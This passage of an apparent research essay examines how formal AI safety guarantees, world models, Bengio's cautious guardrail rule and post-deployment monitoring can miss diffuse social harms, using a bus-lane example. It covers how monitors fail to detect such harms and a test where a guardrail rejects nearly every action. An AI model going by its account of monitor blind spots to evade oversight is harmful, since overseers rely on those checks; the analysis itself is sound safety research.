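| Revise the model after deployment | Reduces it over time | Helps if the harm disturbs something that people measure |

**Bounded domains.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with simple, limited guarantees, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. These guarantees are useful because they block the dangerous event itself, but social effects easily spread beyond the system they cover. A company could prove that its rent-setting software has no bugs and never leaks data, and the software could still push up rents across a country.

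Using several world models can supply a missing variable, because one model may include riders when another doesn't. Bengio and colleagues would give their system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least wouldn't miss a harm that researchers already understand. They acknowledge that there is no guarantee it will find a better theory that nobody has thought of. A theory that starts with a probability of zero also stays at zero whatever the evidence, because the update multiplies the starting probability by how well the theory fits the data.

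Scientist AI's preference for short theories creates another difficulty, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. Suppose one theory describes only traffic, and another needs ten more bits to include riders' patience. If the data contain only street scenes, both fit equally well, so the second theory remains 1,024 times less likely than the first. Even the cautious rule would then exclude the second theory unless α were below about 0.1 percent. Ridership records could reverse the ranking, but only if somebody decides to collect them.

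**Caution where models disagree** is the natural response to the three theories about the bus lane, but it can block too much. Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 rule on an agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times, where an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail considered so many theories that it rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Social forecasts would make this trade-off harder, because almost any large plan is harmful under some plausible theory. Yet if every theory leaves out the riders, their forecasts may match completely, giving the guardrail no reason for caution.

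**Revision after deployment.** *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their models as they act and correct departures from the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor a system for signs that its model is wrong, and switch to a safe backup if they appear. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass the check again. Shorter periods leave less time for errors to accumulate. If a model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong each day, a plan proven safe in the model has at least a 69 percent chance of remaining safe for a year, and at least a 97 percent chance of remaining safe for a month.

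Those figures cover only errors that matter to the specification. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety and that errors can persist through updates. A monitor on the vans would compare predicted and actual traffic. As riders left the buses, traffic might change too little to raise an alarm. When the agency cut the route, the model could learn to expect fewer buses and become more accurate without recording that anyone had lost a service. The company would probably learn of the problem sooner through a telephone complaints line.
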